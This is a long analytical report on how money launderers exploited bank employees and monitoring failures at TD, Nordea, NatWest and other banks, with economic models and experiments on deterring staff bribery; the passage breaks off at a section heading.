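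Prosecutors did not have to trace the source of every payment to prove the charges. Transmitting money without a license is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. The laundering charge covered international transfers meant to promote a crime, in this case defrauding the Russian government of taxes and duties, so the money did not have to be criminal proceeds.

American prosecutors would have had difficulty proving more without Russia's help. They asked for it in 1999 and apparently got little, as Russian officials were then saying that most of the transfers had broken no Russian law. Russia took a very different view of the harm in its later lawsuit.

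At least one payment had a clear link to a violent crime. In June 1998, the BECS account received $300,000 in ransom for a Russian businessman kidnapped in Russia.

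## Cases in which the controls failed and no bribe was found

Launderers paid employees at TD and the Bank of New York, and customers allegedly paid bankers at Danske's Estonian branch. Other banks, and TD itself in other cases, let suspicious money through on a similar scale without any known bribe.

### The jewelry network at TD

In March 2021, a month after David's last recorded transactions, a group that claimed to deal in wholesale diamonds, gold and jewelry began using TD. The group held accounts for at least five shell companies. TD knew the companies were connected because they had the same signatories, according to the Department of Justice.

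Over about 13 months, the group deposited more than $122 million in cash in its main account and quickly moved most of it to its other accounts at TD. The monitoring system raised no alerts on the main account. One of the cash scenarios that TD had switched off around 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts.

TD also had scenarios to detect money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, but they did not cover transfers between TD accounts. An employee pointed out this gap in mid-2019. Managers put a new scenario on a list in early 2020, but TD never built it, so about $120 million in rapid transfers raised no alerts either.

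TD rated the accounts as high-risk because of the supposed trade in precious metals. It therefore reviewed them periodically but did not monitor them more strictly. The OCC had told TD in 2015 to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Executives paused the project to do this in October 2016, revived it briefly, and stopped it again in 2017, partly because of the cost. TD still told the OCC in three successive years that it was developing the monitoring scenarios for these customers.

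Branch staff sent two internal referrals about the group and pointed out that its cash deposits were "excessive for their type of industry." TD filed no SAR until law enforcement contacted the bank in April 2022. By then the group had moved nearly $120 million of its eventual $123 million.

The missing alerts might not have been enough, since TD received many referrals about David and still let him continue. But the bank would have found it hard to explain away 161 alerts on a customer it already considered high-risk.

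### Nordea's archived alerts

Nordea's software in Denmark raised alerts, but the bank archived many of them unexamined. On November 9, 2026, Copenhagen City Court found Nordea partly guilty on two of seven counts over its controls between 2012 and 2015. According to Dagens PS's *Nordea fälld för penningtvätt*, this was the first time a Danish court had ruled on whether a bank broke the money laundering law, because the banks charged earlier had all agreed to pay fines.

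ABC Color reported that Nordea had archived more than 200,000 cases instead of informing the authorities, and that the court found the bank had failed in its duty to monitor suspicious transactions. The court also found the bank negligent in its dealings with six companies that bought €200 and €500 notes.

NSK, the Danish prosecution and police unit for serious crime, alleged in its indictment, *Anklageskrift* (2024), that Nordea archived alerts in bulk once a week because it lacked the resources to examine them. The bank archived 133,698 alerts in 2014, about 2,600 a week, and 78,364 in 2015, about 3,400 a week up to June 10, when the period covered by the charge ends. Prosecutors named no employee and did not specify whether the archiving was manual or automatic.

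This is the prosecutors' account, but the partial conviction suggests the court accepted at least the main part of it. Nordea's routine would have dismissed alerts for every customer, whereas a bribed analyst might dismiss a handful for one. Even if 95% of the alerts were false, as the industry estimates, more than 10,000 genuine ones would have gone into the archive.

Nordea would have needed roughly 25 to 35 more analysts to review the alerts, assuming each got through 20 a day, or about 100 a week. That is a fair number of people, but a large bank could hire that many.

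Even with more analysts, Nordea might have missed the customers that worried prosecutors most, 25 mostly Russian-owned companies at a small international branch in Copenhagen. The companies received 17,726 payments worth nearly DKK 25 billion. Prosecutors alleged that the bank's monitoring scenarios did not suit this kind of customer, and they counted only 90 neglected alerts on 16 of the companies. The court appears to have acquitted Nordea on this count, which was by far the largest.

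Nordea did not need software to see that the sales behind the banknote charge were suspicious. Denmark's financial intelligence unit had warned in its 2010 annual report that criminals were the main users of the €500 note. According to the indictment, Nordea sold €153 million in cash to the customers in question from mid-2012 to the end of 2015, including €104 million in €500 notes and €41 million in €200 notes. About 94% of the money was in the two denominations easiest to carry in bulk.

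### Nordea's fine and defence

The court fined Nordea DKK 155 million, or about €20 million. Prosecutors had asked for more than 40 times as much, DKK 6.6 billion, which was about a quarter of the DKK 26 billion covered by the charges. That formula comes from legislation in force since 2019, according to The Paypers (2026). Danske's Danish fine in 2022 followed the same formula. The acquittals probably explain much of the gap, because the 25 companies accounted for nearly all of the DKK 26 billion.

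Nordea denied breaking the law. Its general counsel in Denmark, Anders Holkmann Olsen, conceded that the bank's systems had not always been good enough but said that no better ones existed at the time, according to Finansavisen's *Nordea nekter straffskyld i hvitvaskingssak* (2025). The bank also argued that prosecutors were judging it partly by rules introduced later.

These arguments may partly excuse the scenarios, since a bank in 2013 could not buy the software available in 2025, but they are a weak excuse for archiving alerts that the existing system had already raised. Prosecutors also quoted an internal document stating that the bank should monitor customers' payments continuously but that of course it could not.

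Neither side appealed, so the fine stands. State prosecutor Jens-Christian Bülow said his office still disagreed with the acquittals. But he said the evidence about events more than ten years old would be hard to strengthen, and he was not confident enough that a higher court would rule differently, according to B.T.'s *Anklagemyndigheden dropper anke af Nordea-dom* (2026).

Nordea (2026) stressed in its statement on the verdict that it had not been charged with money laundering or with assisting in it. The bank added that no current or former employee had been a suspect in the case.

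### NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

NatWest, a British bank, investigated the alerts and internal referrals about its customer Fowler Oldfield, but its reviewers repeatedly cleared the customer. Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million over five years, including about £264 million in cash.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, brought its first criminal case over money laundering failings against NatWest. The bank pleaded guilty to three offences in October 2021. That December, the judge set out the facts both sides had agreed in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021).

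Fowler Oldfield bought and sold gold in Bradford. NatWest turned it down as a customer in 2011 because of the risk, but the relationship manager applied again with more information, and a team that handled exceptions approved the account. The bank expected the company to have sales of about £15 million a year and did not expect to handle any cash for it.

In November 2013 the company began to deposit large amounts of cash and then send the money electronically to gold suppliers. It paid in about £149,000 that month and £2.35 million in June 2014. At the peak it deposited up to £1.8 million a day.

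In December 2013, just after the cash began to arrive, Fowler Oldfield's rating in NatWest's records changed from high risk to low. This seems to have been an accident, although a launderer would have paid well for the change. The bank was updating its records on all its commercial customers, and at some point its description of the company's business changed from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores." NatWest could not establish exactly how this led to the lower rating. The relationship manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, and it stayed there for almost two years.

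NatWest's monitoring system also misclassified cash that came in through the bank's cash centres as cheques, so the scenarios for cash did not apply to it. The scenarios for cheques were less strict, and for most of the relationship there were none. At times the bank had switched them off because they raised too many alerts.

A broader rule, which NatWest called the "Security Blanket," compared each account's activity with past patterns. It gave extra weight to cash, so the misreading weakened this rule too. Nobody reviewed the rule between 2008 and 2016. The software also adjusted to the outcomes of earlier alerts, so each time an investigator cleared Fowler Oldfield, another alert became less likely.

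### How NatWest's reviewers answered the warnings

The system still raised ten alerts on Fowler Oldfield, and staff sent 11 internal referrals.

Staff at the cash centre in Washington, a town in north-east England, were among the most persistent in raising concerns. They noticed many Scottish banknotes, which was odd for a business in Bradford, and a musty smell that suggested somebody had stored the cash for a long time. They reported their concerns repeatedly in the summer of 2014 and set up a team to watch the deposits. The manager of the Basingstoke cash centre reported that the activity was the most suspicious he had ever seen. A financial crime manager decided that the file already contained enough explanation.

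Other branches and cash centres, including some that took in between £12 million and £43 million, reported nothing. Some of the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under the weight, and sometimes there was too much to fit in the safes.

Most of the warnings went to a new office in Borehamwood, where the investigators were inexperienced and often left. Many of them cared more about closing alerts within 30 days than about investigating them thoroughly. They did not ask for the customer's file or risk rating, and until at least April 2015 they had no access to the system where the relationship manager kept his notes.

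So they relied heavily on what he told them. The records of 19 investigations contain no assessment of whether the company's change of business was credible. The investigators also considered each warning separately and did not ask why there had been so many.

In July 2014 the National Crime Agency, which receives SARs in Britain, sent NatWest a formal request for information about Fowler Oldfield because of the Scottish banknotes. The bank's financial intelligence unit had doubts about the relationship manager's explanations, but nobody entered those doubts in the database the investigators used. In 2015 the relationship manager assured the bank that the activity was "fully explained," and it accepted his word. A review in March 2016 described the amount of cash as "common to the sector."

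NatWest filed 13 SARs on Fowler Oldfield itself, all after the police told the bank in June 2016 about their investigation.

A tight budget explains less of the failure at NatWest than at TD, because NatWest's parent group authorised £700 million of spending on its anti-money-laundering systems and controls between 2010 and 2015. The bank also made no profit from the customer, because an unpaid loan exceeded the roughly £400,000 it earned in fees.

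Cockerill fined NatWest £264.8 million. She started with the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield had deposited during the period of the offences and cut it by 40%, mainly because the bank had not itself laundered money. She then doubled the result, added 15% for further punishment and deterrence, and took off a third for the guilty plea. The fine came to 92% of the deposits. A Danish court fined Nordea 0.6% of the transactions in its case for failures of monitoring, but acquitted the bank on most of the charges.

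### How the amounts compare with the bribery cases

Fowler Oldfield paid in about £201 million in cash between November 2013 and June 2016, which is more than £6 million a month, or roughly $10 million at the exchange rates of the time. TD's jewelry network moved about $9 million a month until law enforcement contacted the bank. David, who gave out gift cards, moved about $12.5 million a month. The accounts that Nunez-Flores opened for bribes handled less than $1 million a month, partly because cash machines pay out small amounts.

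So a launderer can move very large sums through a bank without a known insider. In all three cases where no bribe was found, the bank's own failures helped launderers more than any one bribed employee could have. For example, a teller at TD could not have switched off a cash-monitoring scenario for ten years, nor could an analyst at Nordea have quietly dismissed 200,000 alerts.

These cases cannot show what share of laundering depends on bribery. They are well known because they ended in prosecutions of large banks, and smaller failures, with or without bribery, may never become public. The Nordea case is also hard to compare with the others by amount because the court did not have to decide how much of the money was criminal.

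The jewelry network helps to explain what David was paying for. The tellers he paid were taking cash for other people's accounts, but prosecutors do not describe anything similar at the jewelry companies, whose deposits were suspicious mainly because of their size. If the accounts' own signatories made those deposits, the network had less need for tellers to cooperate.

### Could investigators have missed a bribe?

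An employee may have taken a bribe in one of these cases without being caught. TD did not detect its five insiders until agents arrested Nunez-Flores. Without that arrest, the withdrawals in Colombia would probably look like another monitoring failure.

The suspicion of bribery is weakest where a failure applied to every customer. TD switched off its cash scenarios about ten years before the jewelry network arrived, and NatWest's software misread cash from other customers too. Nordea's archiving covered alerts in general, so a launderer who knew about it would have had little reason to pay anyone. Bribery is more plausible where an employee made a decision about one customer, such as what to do with the two referrals about the jewelry network.

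An undiscovered bribe is most plausible at NatWest. The relationship manager argued for taking on Fowler Oldfield, described its business inaccurately and reassured the people who asked about it, as a bribed banker would. The bank's lawyer suggested that he saw the customer often and may have come to trust it. Cockerill noted that nobody had suggested any criminal intent. However, these were strict liability offences, so prosecutors only had to prove that NatWest had broken the rules, and the court did not need to examine the manager's motives closely.

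Some of his conduct suggests that he was not bribed. He raised the company's risk rating from low to medium, and in June 2014 he wrote in the bank's system that its change of business had "significant money laundering implications." A banker bribed by the company would have had good reason not to record that. His assistant was also one of the employees who sent internal referrals. Misplaced trust seems a better explanation than bribery, though the court's account is not conclusive.

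The absence of suspects at Nordea is weaker evidence against bribery than it might seem. *Media contributions*, Copenhagen Business School's list of its researchers' press appearances, includes a January 2026 FinansWatch article whose headline reported that police had skipped Nordea's top management in their investigation. The headline quoted someone calling this "clearly atypical." This is not evidence of bribery, but if police did not investigate top managers, they were unlikely to find any who were corrupt.

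The most direct evidence of a bribe would be money or gifts passing from the customer or their associates to an employee or their family. As at Danske's Estonian branch, a bank that searched only its own accounts could miss this evidence.

The employee's other work can also help show whether he was bribed. A gullible relationship manager will probably accept weak explanations from many customers, while a bribed one may be strict with everyone except the customer who pays him. Investigators could check whether an analyst kept taking alerts about one customer out of turn. For a bulk archive like Nordea's, they would want to know who set it up and whether anyone added particular customers' alerts by hand.

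Launderers who plead guilty may also name the people they paid, as David did. By December 2021, 11 people had pleaded guilty in connection with cash delivered to Fowler Oldfield's premises. The people who ran the operation would know about the company's dealings with its bank, but a courier might not, so a courier's failure to name a bribed employee would prove little.

If one of them did name the relationship manager, that would explain why he kept vouching for the company, but not why the software counted cash as cheques or why nobody tested his story in 19 investigations.

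## What the cases share and what a bribe buys

The insiders at TD, Danske and the Bank of New York held different jobs, but launderers mostly paid them for the same few kinds of help. The table shows each payment as a share of the sum moved, calculated from published totals, and most of the payment figures are minimums. The Danske row describes allegations, which the six defendants deny.

| Insider and job | Human act bought | Payment | Sum moved | Payment ÷ sum (arithmetic) | Duration | Who exposed it |
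|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD branch staff who served David | Supplying facts | Over $57,000 in gift cards | $474 million | 0.012% | January 2018 to February 2021 | Federal agents following David |
| Wilfredo Aquino, TD assistant manager | Supplying facts | Over $11,000 in gift cards | $92 million | 0.012% | 2019 to February 2021 | Prosecutors, after David's plea |
| Oscar Marcel Nunez-Flores, TD sales leader | Vouching | $500 to $2,500 an account, for about 63 accounts | $26.9 million | 0.1 to 0.6% | March 2021 to October 2023 | Federal agents |
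| Leonardo Ayala, TD retail banker | Vouching, lifting blocks | Over $6,000 | $5.5 million | 0.11% | June to November 2023 | Probably TD and investigators, after Nunez-Flores's arrest |
| Gerardo Aquino, TD retail banker | Vouching, lifting blocks | Over $8,000 | $4.8 million | 0.17% | April 2022 to November 2023 | Probably TD and investigators, after Nunez-Flores's arrest |
| Six former Danske Estonia employees (alleged) | Vouching | Fees, total unknown | $1.61 billion and €6.1 million | Unknown | 2007 to 2015 | A colleague, then police and journalists |
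| Lucy Edwards, Bank of New York vice president | Vouching | $1.8 million, shared with her husband | $7 billion | 0.026% | February 1996 to July 1999 | Another bank's SAR, then federal investigators |

The table lists no alert analysts, the staff who close alerts. Tellers and bankers are easier to reach than analysts and can help before the software has anything to flag. Corruptly dismissed alerts are also hard to spot, so the absence of analysts from the table doesn't prove that nobody bribes them.

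Only Ayala and Gerardo Aquino reversed a step the bank had already taken to stop the money. The others gave the software false or incomplete information, or got customers past the initial checks, and the software then worked as usual.

None of the three banks was the first to expose its own insiders. Republic New York's software picked up a trail that led to Edwards's accounts. Her reputation protected those accounts only inside her own bank, and an insider can do little about what another bank notices.

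Most of the schemes also lasted a long time. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of certified fraud examiners about cases they had investigated, the median fraud in banking and financial services lasted eight months before detection. Of the schemes in the table, only Ayala's was shorter. Most of the frauds in the survey involved theft from the employer, who may eventually notice the loss, but a bank used for laundering loses nothing at first and may even earn fees.

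### Why the bribes could be so small

An employee gains on average by accepting a bribe if it exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught. If a banker puts the chance at 2% and the loss at $300,000, counting prison, legal bills and a ruined career, he gains from any bribe above $6,000. These numbers are illustrative, but Ayala took close to $6,000.

Ayala earned little for the risk he took. Launderers used his accounts and cards to make more than 12,000 withdrawals in Colombia, according to the IRS's *TD bank insider sentenced to prison for accepting bribes* (2026), so he earned about 50 cents per withdrawal. He was sentenced to 24 months, or one month for every $250 in bribes. He presumably thought he was very unlikely to be caught or, judging by his bragging, gave it little thought.

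Most employees would refuse far more than $6,000 because they think helping launderers is wrong. But a launderer needs only one willing employee, so the bribes in the table probably went to people who would accept much less than the average employee.

The bribes also came in installments. The first one puts the banker's job and liberty at risk, and each later one adds only a little to that risk. If opening one more account raises the chance of detection from 2% to 2.1%, his expected loss rises by $300. That would explain why some accounts at TD cost launderers only a few hundred dollars.

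David's tellers may have thought they faced almost no risk, because leaving the pre-filled name on a form looked like a habit and plenty of their colleagues did it too.

A banker who opens an account runs about the same risk whether $40,000 or $4 million later passes through it, although a larger sum may attract more attention and a longer sentence. The bribe therefore becomes a smaller percentage of the money as the sum rises. Edwards and her husband received about 300 times as much as Ayala, but their percentage was less than a quarter of his.

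All this explains the least an employee might accept. The most a launderer will pay is the amount the insider saves him compared with his next-best route. Suppose moving $1 million through a bribed banker costs the launderer $20,000 less in fees, delays and seizures than his best alternative. He would then pay up to $20,000, and the two would settle between that and the banker's minimum.

A launderer at TD had good alternatives to any one corrupt banker. The bank had more than 1,100 branches, according to the Department of Justice, and David used about 100 of them. If a corrupt banker asked for too much money, the launderer could go to another one, or to a careless banker who, without a bribe, would accept a screenshot of a passport.

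The percentages also make the bribes look smaller than they were to the launderer, who keeps only a fee on the money he moves. Chinese money laundering networks can charge Mexican drug cartels lower fees than other launderers do because they make most of their revenue by selling the cartels' dollars to Chinese citizens who want to get around their country's currency controls (FinCEN, 2025). If David had kept 1% of the $474 million, he would have earned about $4.7 million, and the gift cards would have cost him 1.2% of that, which is still a small share but 100 times the figure in the table.

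Some insiders got a larger share. Edward Low received about 5.5% of what thieves stole from TD customers, a crime that is riskier for an employee. Police suspect that Erik Lidmets at Danske Estonia received $500,000 in connection with about $2 million of embezzled money, or 25%. A payment that large would look more like a partner's share of the crime than a fee for opening an account.

### What it would cost to keep employees honest

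In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how to stop police officers, inspectors and other enforcers from taking bribes. One answer they gave was to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would lower their income.

Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT course slides, uses a simple version of their model. An enforcer earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in another job. If he takes a bribe *b*, his employer detects it with probability *p* and he falls back to *v*. Otherwise he keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty pays at least as well as corruption if

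*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*),

which simplifies to

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the wage premium, the extra pay that the enforcer would lose. With a 2% chance of detection, a bank would need to pay a premium of $294,000 to make a $6,000 bribe unattractive. For an employee who expects to stay ten years, that is $29,400 a year, ignoring interest. A bank with 1,100 branches and ten people in each would spend about $323 million a year, or more than $3 billion over the decade, which happens to be roughly what TD owed in penalties.

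If the bank raised the chance of detection to 4%, the necessary premium would fall to $144,000. Improving detection therefore looks much cheaper than raising pay, unless the improvement is very expensive. The threat of prison also reduces the premium, since it adds to the employee's loss at no cost to the bank.

Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post a bond, which they would forfeit for misconduct. A pension that depends on good behavior works similarly, but a new employee has little pension to lose. TD hired Ayala in February 2023, and he was taking bribes by June. A bond posted on his first day would have solved this problem in theory, but few applicants for retail banking jobs could afford to post $294,000.

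Higher pay would not have been a practical way to deter Edwards. At a 2% chance of detection, the bank would have needed to pay her a premium of about $88 million to offset a bribe of $1.8 million. Comparing account signatories with the staff list would have cost far less.

Another approach would be severe punishment. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* describes Gary Becker's 1968 argument that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous penalty. If the chance of detection were 0.1%, it would take a $6 million penalty to offset a $6,000 bribe. Bank counter staff could not pay that, so the penalty would have to be a long prison sentence.

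US law allows up to 30 years in prison for bank bribery, but launderers still found several TD employees willing to help. A severe penalty deters people only if they believe they could receive it. These employees may not have known about the maximum, and Ayala's sentence was far below it.

Some evidence supports the basic theory. *On the economic incentives for taking bribes*, a statistical study of public officials, found less bribe-taking where conviction was more likely and punishment harsher, and more where officials earned little compared with private sector workers. It didn't cover bank staff, whose opportunities and motives may differ from those of public officials.

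### Paying for information

The economist Jean Tirole analyzed bribery as a problem of hidden information. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an employer who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to keep from the employer. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge any.

The worker will pay the supervisor to stay silent, up to the amount he would lose from disclosure. To keep the supervisor honest, the employer has to reward disclosure with at least as much as the worker would pay. The employer can also reduce the bribe the worker is willing to pay by changing his contract so that he gains less when the evidence stays hidden.

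A TD teller was in much the same position as Tirole's supervisor, with David as the worker. The teller knew who was depositing the cash and could tell the bank or keep quiet. David had a lot at stake, so the model suggests TD would have had to offer a generous reward for naming him.

Several employees reported the network without mention of a reward, and TD's investigators told branches to stop sending referrals. Tirole assumes that the employer wants the information. When the employer does not, paying more for reports would only produce more reports that nobody uses.

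Nunez-Flores doesn't fit the model either, because he could forge information. He supplied customers whom nobody at the bank had met, and a reward for disclosing true facts gives little protection against a banker who invents false ones. Tirole's idea of reducing the stakes is more useful here. If TD had enforced its limit of 15 debit cards per business account, each false account would have been worth less to the launderers, and they would have had less reason to pay for it.

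In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) added the inspector's effort to the problem. Their inspector monitors pollution from a factory and may take a bribe to overlook it. They found that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

This can happen when the inspector looks hard for pollution partly because he hopes the factory will pay him to ignore it. If a heavier penalty makes bribes less attractive, he may stop looking. The factory is then less likely to be fined or asked for a bribe, so it pollutes more. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate it. The employer would then need to find a better way to motivate him.

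The surprising result probably doesn't apply to the bribed bankers at TD, because they weren't looking for launderers in the hope of a bribe. The point about effort applies well to NatWest, where many investigators put speed before thoroughness. A heavier penalty for bribery would not have made them ask for Fowler Oldfield's file.

### The chance that at least one person accepts

A launderer can find someone to bribe even at a bank where most employees are honest. If each of 100 employees has an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore about 63%. With 500 employees, it is more than 99%.

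Careful hiring offers limited protection. If a bank with 11,000 branch employees cut the share who would accept a bribe from 1% to 0.1%, it would still employ about 11 such people.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people in the same branch share a manager and learn from one another what is acceptable. In the extreme case, either everyone in a branch of ten would accept a bribe or nobody would. The 100 employees would then amount to only ten independent chances, and the probability of finding any corruption among them would fall to just under 10%. But a launderer who did find it would have ten helpers and no honest colleagues in the branch. The alleged business in Danske's Estonian unit is closer to this case than to one of scattered individuals.

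The launderer also has to find a willing employee, and asking around is dangerous. If 1% of employees were willing, he might have to approach about 100 people. If each person who refused had a 5% chance of reporting him, he would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 99 refusals without a report.

David's gift cards may have helped him avoid this problem, whether or not he planned it. He could give them to tellers without asking for anything illegal, then see who was happy to keep serving him. A recommendation from an existing insider would be safer still. A network could also get one of its own members a job at a bank, as FinCEN warns, and wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Prosecutors have not said that anyone at TD joined the bank for that purpose.

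A large bank should therefore assume that it employs somebody who would accept a bribe, and ask how much that person could do alone. This is the main argument for requiring a second employee's approval.

### How common insiders are

Nobody seems to know how many bank employees work for launderers. FinCEN's advisory says that Chinese networks "may" recruit them, but gives no number. It cites a Homeland Security official's testimony to a Senate caucus and David's guilty plea. It lists many warning signs for banks to look for in customers and businesses, but none in their own staff.

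This seems like a missed opportunity, because banks use such advisories. FinCEN later received more than 500 SARs that cited this advisory and described about $7.1 billion in suspicious transactions. A few warning signs for staff might have produced useful evidence about insiders.

FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, an analysis released alongside the advisory, covers a much larger set, 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024. They describe about $312 billion in suspicious activity, though some of that money may be legitimate or counted more than once. About a third of the reports mention cash deposits, and people without authority over the account sometimes made these deposits, as David did.

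FinCEN did not count insiders in these reports either. It built the collection by searching for customers with Chinese passports and for keywords associated with the networks, not for corrupt employees. It also cautions that the reports cover only activity that somebody identified and reported, which insiders often work to prevent. TD's own reports on David's network hardly ever named him, let alone the staff who took his gift cards.

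ACFE's survey is more directly about employees. It covers 2,402 frauds that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, of which 439 took place in banking and financial services. About 41% of the banking cases, or roughly 180, involved corruption. Ordinary employees committed 59% of the banking frauds, managers 29%, and owners or executives 9%. The TD cases are broadly similar, since most of the people who took bribes there were junior.

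Those 180 cases show that corruption among bank staff is more than a handful of famous scandals. But ACFE's definition of corruption includes conflicts of interest, illegal gratuities and extortion as well as bribery. A loan officer who took a kickback from a borrower would count, and most of the cases may not have involved launderers. ACFE also warns that the number of cases from an industry doesn't show how common fraud is there, because that number depends on which examiners took part.

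British cases help show whether the pattern at TD was limited to one bank. In December 2017 a court sentenced Jinal Pethad, an employee of Barclays in London, to six years and four months in prison. He had used false identity documents to set up 105 sham accounts for two launderers, Pavel Gincota and Ion Turcan, according to WiredGov's *Bank employee abused position to launder millions* (2017). The accounts received more than £2.5 million that criminals had stolen with the Dridex malware. Pethad also managed the accounts so that the bank's security systems would not block the stolen money.

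Pethad's work closely resembles what Nunez-Flores and Ayala did several years later. He vouched for false customers and then kept the bank's automated checks from interfering with them. His accounts handled an average of about £24,000 each, which suggests the launderers needed many accounts to keep each sum small. The conspiracy he pleaded guilty to ran from 2014 to 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Barclays Bank Insider Sentenced for Role in Dridex Plot*, so it lasted much longer than the median fraud in ACFE's survey.

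The Link's *Indo-British Bank Employee Jailed In UK Money-Laundering Case* reported that investigators found more than £4,000 in cash and seven luxury watches at the employee's home. His total pay is unclear, so we can't tell from his case whether British launderers paid similar rates.

Barclays had another case besides Pethad's. Jones (2017), in *Barclays banker pleads guilty to part in £16m money laundering network*, reported that a manager named Sheth had admitted opening sham accounts for a network that laundered at least £16 million. Sheth helped the network set up around 400 accounts over three years, according to Business Today's *Barclays staff aided Sh2.2bn bank fraud*.

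In both cases, the National Crime Agency was already investigating the launderers. It arrested Pethad the month after Gincota and Turcan went to prison, and its officers saw Sheth meeting the other network while they were watching it. Barclays may have helped, but the investigation of the launderers seems to have led to the bankers, as it did at TD.

This makes the British cases a weaker check than they first appear. They show that insiders at another bank, in another country, did the same work, but not how many others did it for launderers the police never followed.

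The same problem affects every count of insiders, because it can include only those who were exposed. TD and investigators identified five employees who helped launderers move money to Colombia. There were probably about ten such employees if each had a 50% chance of exposure, or about 100 if the chance was 5%, and the count alone can't establish which.

Many cases never reach a court. In ACFE's survey, which covers all industries, organizations referred only 54% of cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Banks depend heavily on customers' trust, so they may have a particularly strong reason to dismiss a corrupt employee quietly.

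The exposed cases are probably also unusual. Police tend to follow large networks, and some of TD's insiders were careless enough to take bribes through their own accounts at the bank. A careful insider who took cash from a small network would be much harder to find, and might charge more. The very low rates in the table could therefore be typical only of insiders who get caught.

TD helped find four of the five only after the first arrest, so exposure was evidently unlikely until someone started looking. Even that search focused on employees who had done similar things, so it would probably have missed a teller who never sent a referral.

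A bank could get a better estimate by choosing accounts at random and checking whether their owners exist and had visited the branch. If it checked 1,000 accounts and found three false ones, it would have a rough idea of the rate without depending on the police. It would still have to find out whether each false account came from a corrupt banker or a careless one.

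## Controls against bribery of staff and the evidence on them

A bank can make its employees less useful to launderers by limiting what one person can do alone, or it can increase the chance that somebody notices bribery. There are plenty of safeguards of both kinds, but little direct evidence that they reduce bribery in banks. Most of the experiments are laboratory games in which people play for small sums.

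### Limits enforced by software

Bribing an employee to approve a request achieves nothing if software refuses the request whatever the employee does. TD's limit of 15 debit cards per business account would have worked this way if the bank's systems had enforced it, although launderers could still have obtained more cards by opening more accounts.

A cap on the total that can leave an account each day would have been harder to get around. The network with up to 46 cards on one TD account could presumably withdraw so much because each card had its own limit. Under an account cap, extra cards would not have let it withdraw more. If the cap had been close to the personal limit, the network would have needed dozens of accounts to withdraw the same amount.

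Software can only enforce limits on things it can measure, such as the number of cards or total withdrawals. It can't tell whether a customer is at the counter. To check this, a bank could require the banker to photograph each new customer and have software compare the photo with the passport. Nunez-Flores would then have had to find someone who looked like each absent customer. David's nominees would have passed, because they often came to the branch in person.

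Strict limits also cause problems for lawful customers. A landscaping company with 40 crews may want 40 cards for fuel, and a low cap on withdrawals in Colombia affects people who support relatives there. Launderers can bribe branch staff who are able to waive the limits, but the bank will lose some honest customers if nobody can waive them. The best compromise is probably to send requests for exceptions to an office that the customer can't visit and the banker doesn't choose, even if the answer takes a few days.

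### Requiring a second approver

Ayala put 25 cards on one account in about an hour without anyone else's agreement. If each employee has a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, and two employees decide independently, the chance that both accept is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Pairing employees is a large improvement. A bank with 11,000 branch employees would expect 110 of them to be willing to accept a bribe. If it divided them into 5,500 fixed pairs, it would expect an average of about 0.5 pairs in which both would accept.

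The calculation assumes that one employee's decision to accept a bribe is independent of the other's. Without that assumption, the chance that both accept is the chance that the first accepts multiplied by the chance that the second accepts given that the first has. If a corrupt banker can persuade half of his colleagues to join him, the result is 0.5%, 50 times the figure under independence. If he can't persuade anyone but can choose his approver from ten colleagues and knows which of them are corrupt, it is about 0.1%.

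The second approver may also let false requests through out of carelessness, without being bribed. If he signs nine out of ten without reading them, he reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.9%.

Experiments on this safeguard, often called the four-eyes principle, are not encouraging. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game for ten rounds. A briber could send up to 12 units of experimental money, which the experimenter tripled before it reached the official. An official who accepted then decided whether to return the favor, which gave the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

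In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. If the two disagreed, they could vote again and then chat for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% with two, even though adding an official with a veto should make corruption rarer. The rate was still 42% when the two had to split the bribe. Pairs were better than individuals at working out that returning favors would keep the bribes coming, and in their chats, concern for their own earnings tended to displace concern for the public.

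Schikora's game differs from a bank because the briber automatically paid both officials, neither official could report the other, and there was no risk of being caught beyond the fixed cost of 4 units. A second approver at TD might never have heard about the bribe. The result therefore applies better to colleagues who share the money than to an unconnected employee who checks the paperwork.

A small student experiment shows how conversation can undermine independence. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) had 177 people play a similar game. When two officials couldn't talk, each accepted about 50% of bribes and both accepted 25%, as independence predicts. When they could chat for 30 seconds, each accepted 52%, but both accepted 41% rather than the 27% that independence predicts. Talking barely changed how willing people were to take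 a bribe, but it helped them make the same choice. The rewards were only snacks and drinks, so this is weak evidence about bankers.

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) studied a bribery game with two people on the briber's side. Having two people had no effect when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The study is sometimes cited in favor of the four-eyes principle, but it provides little evidence on whether a bank should have two approvers.

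### Why pairs may cheat more

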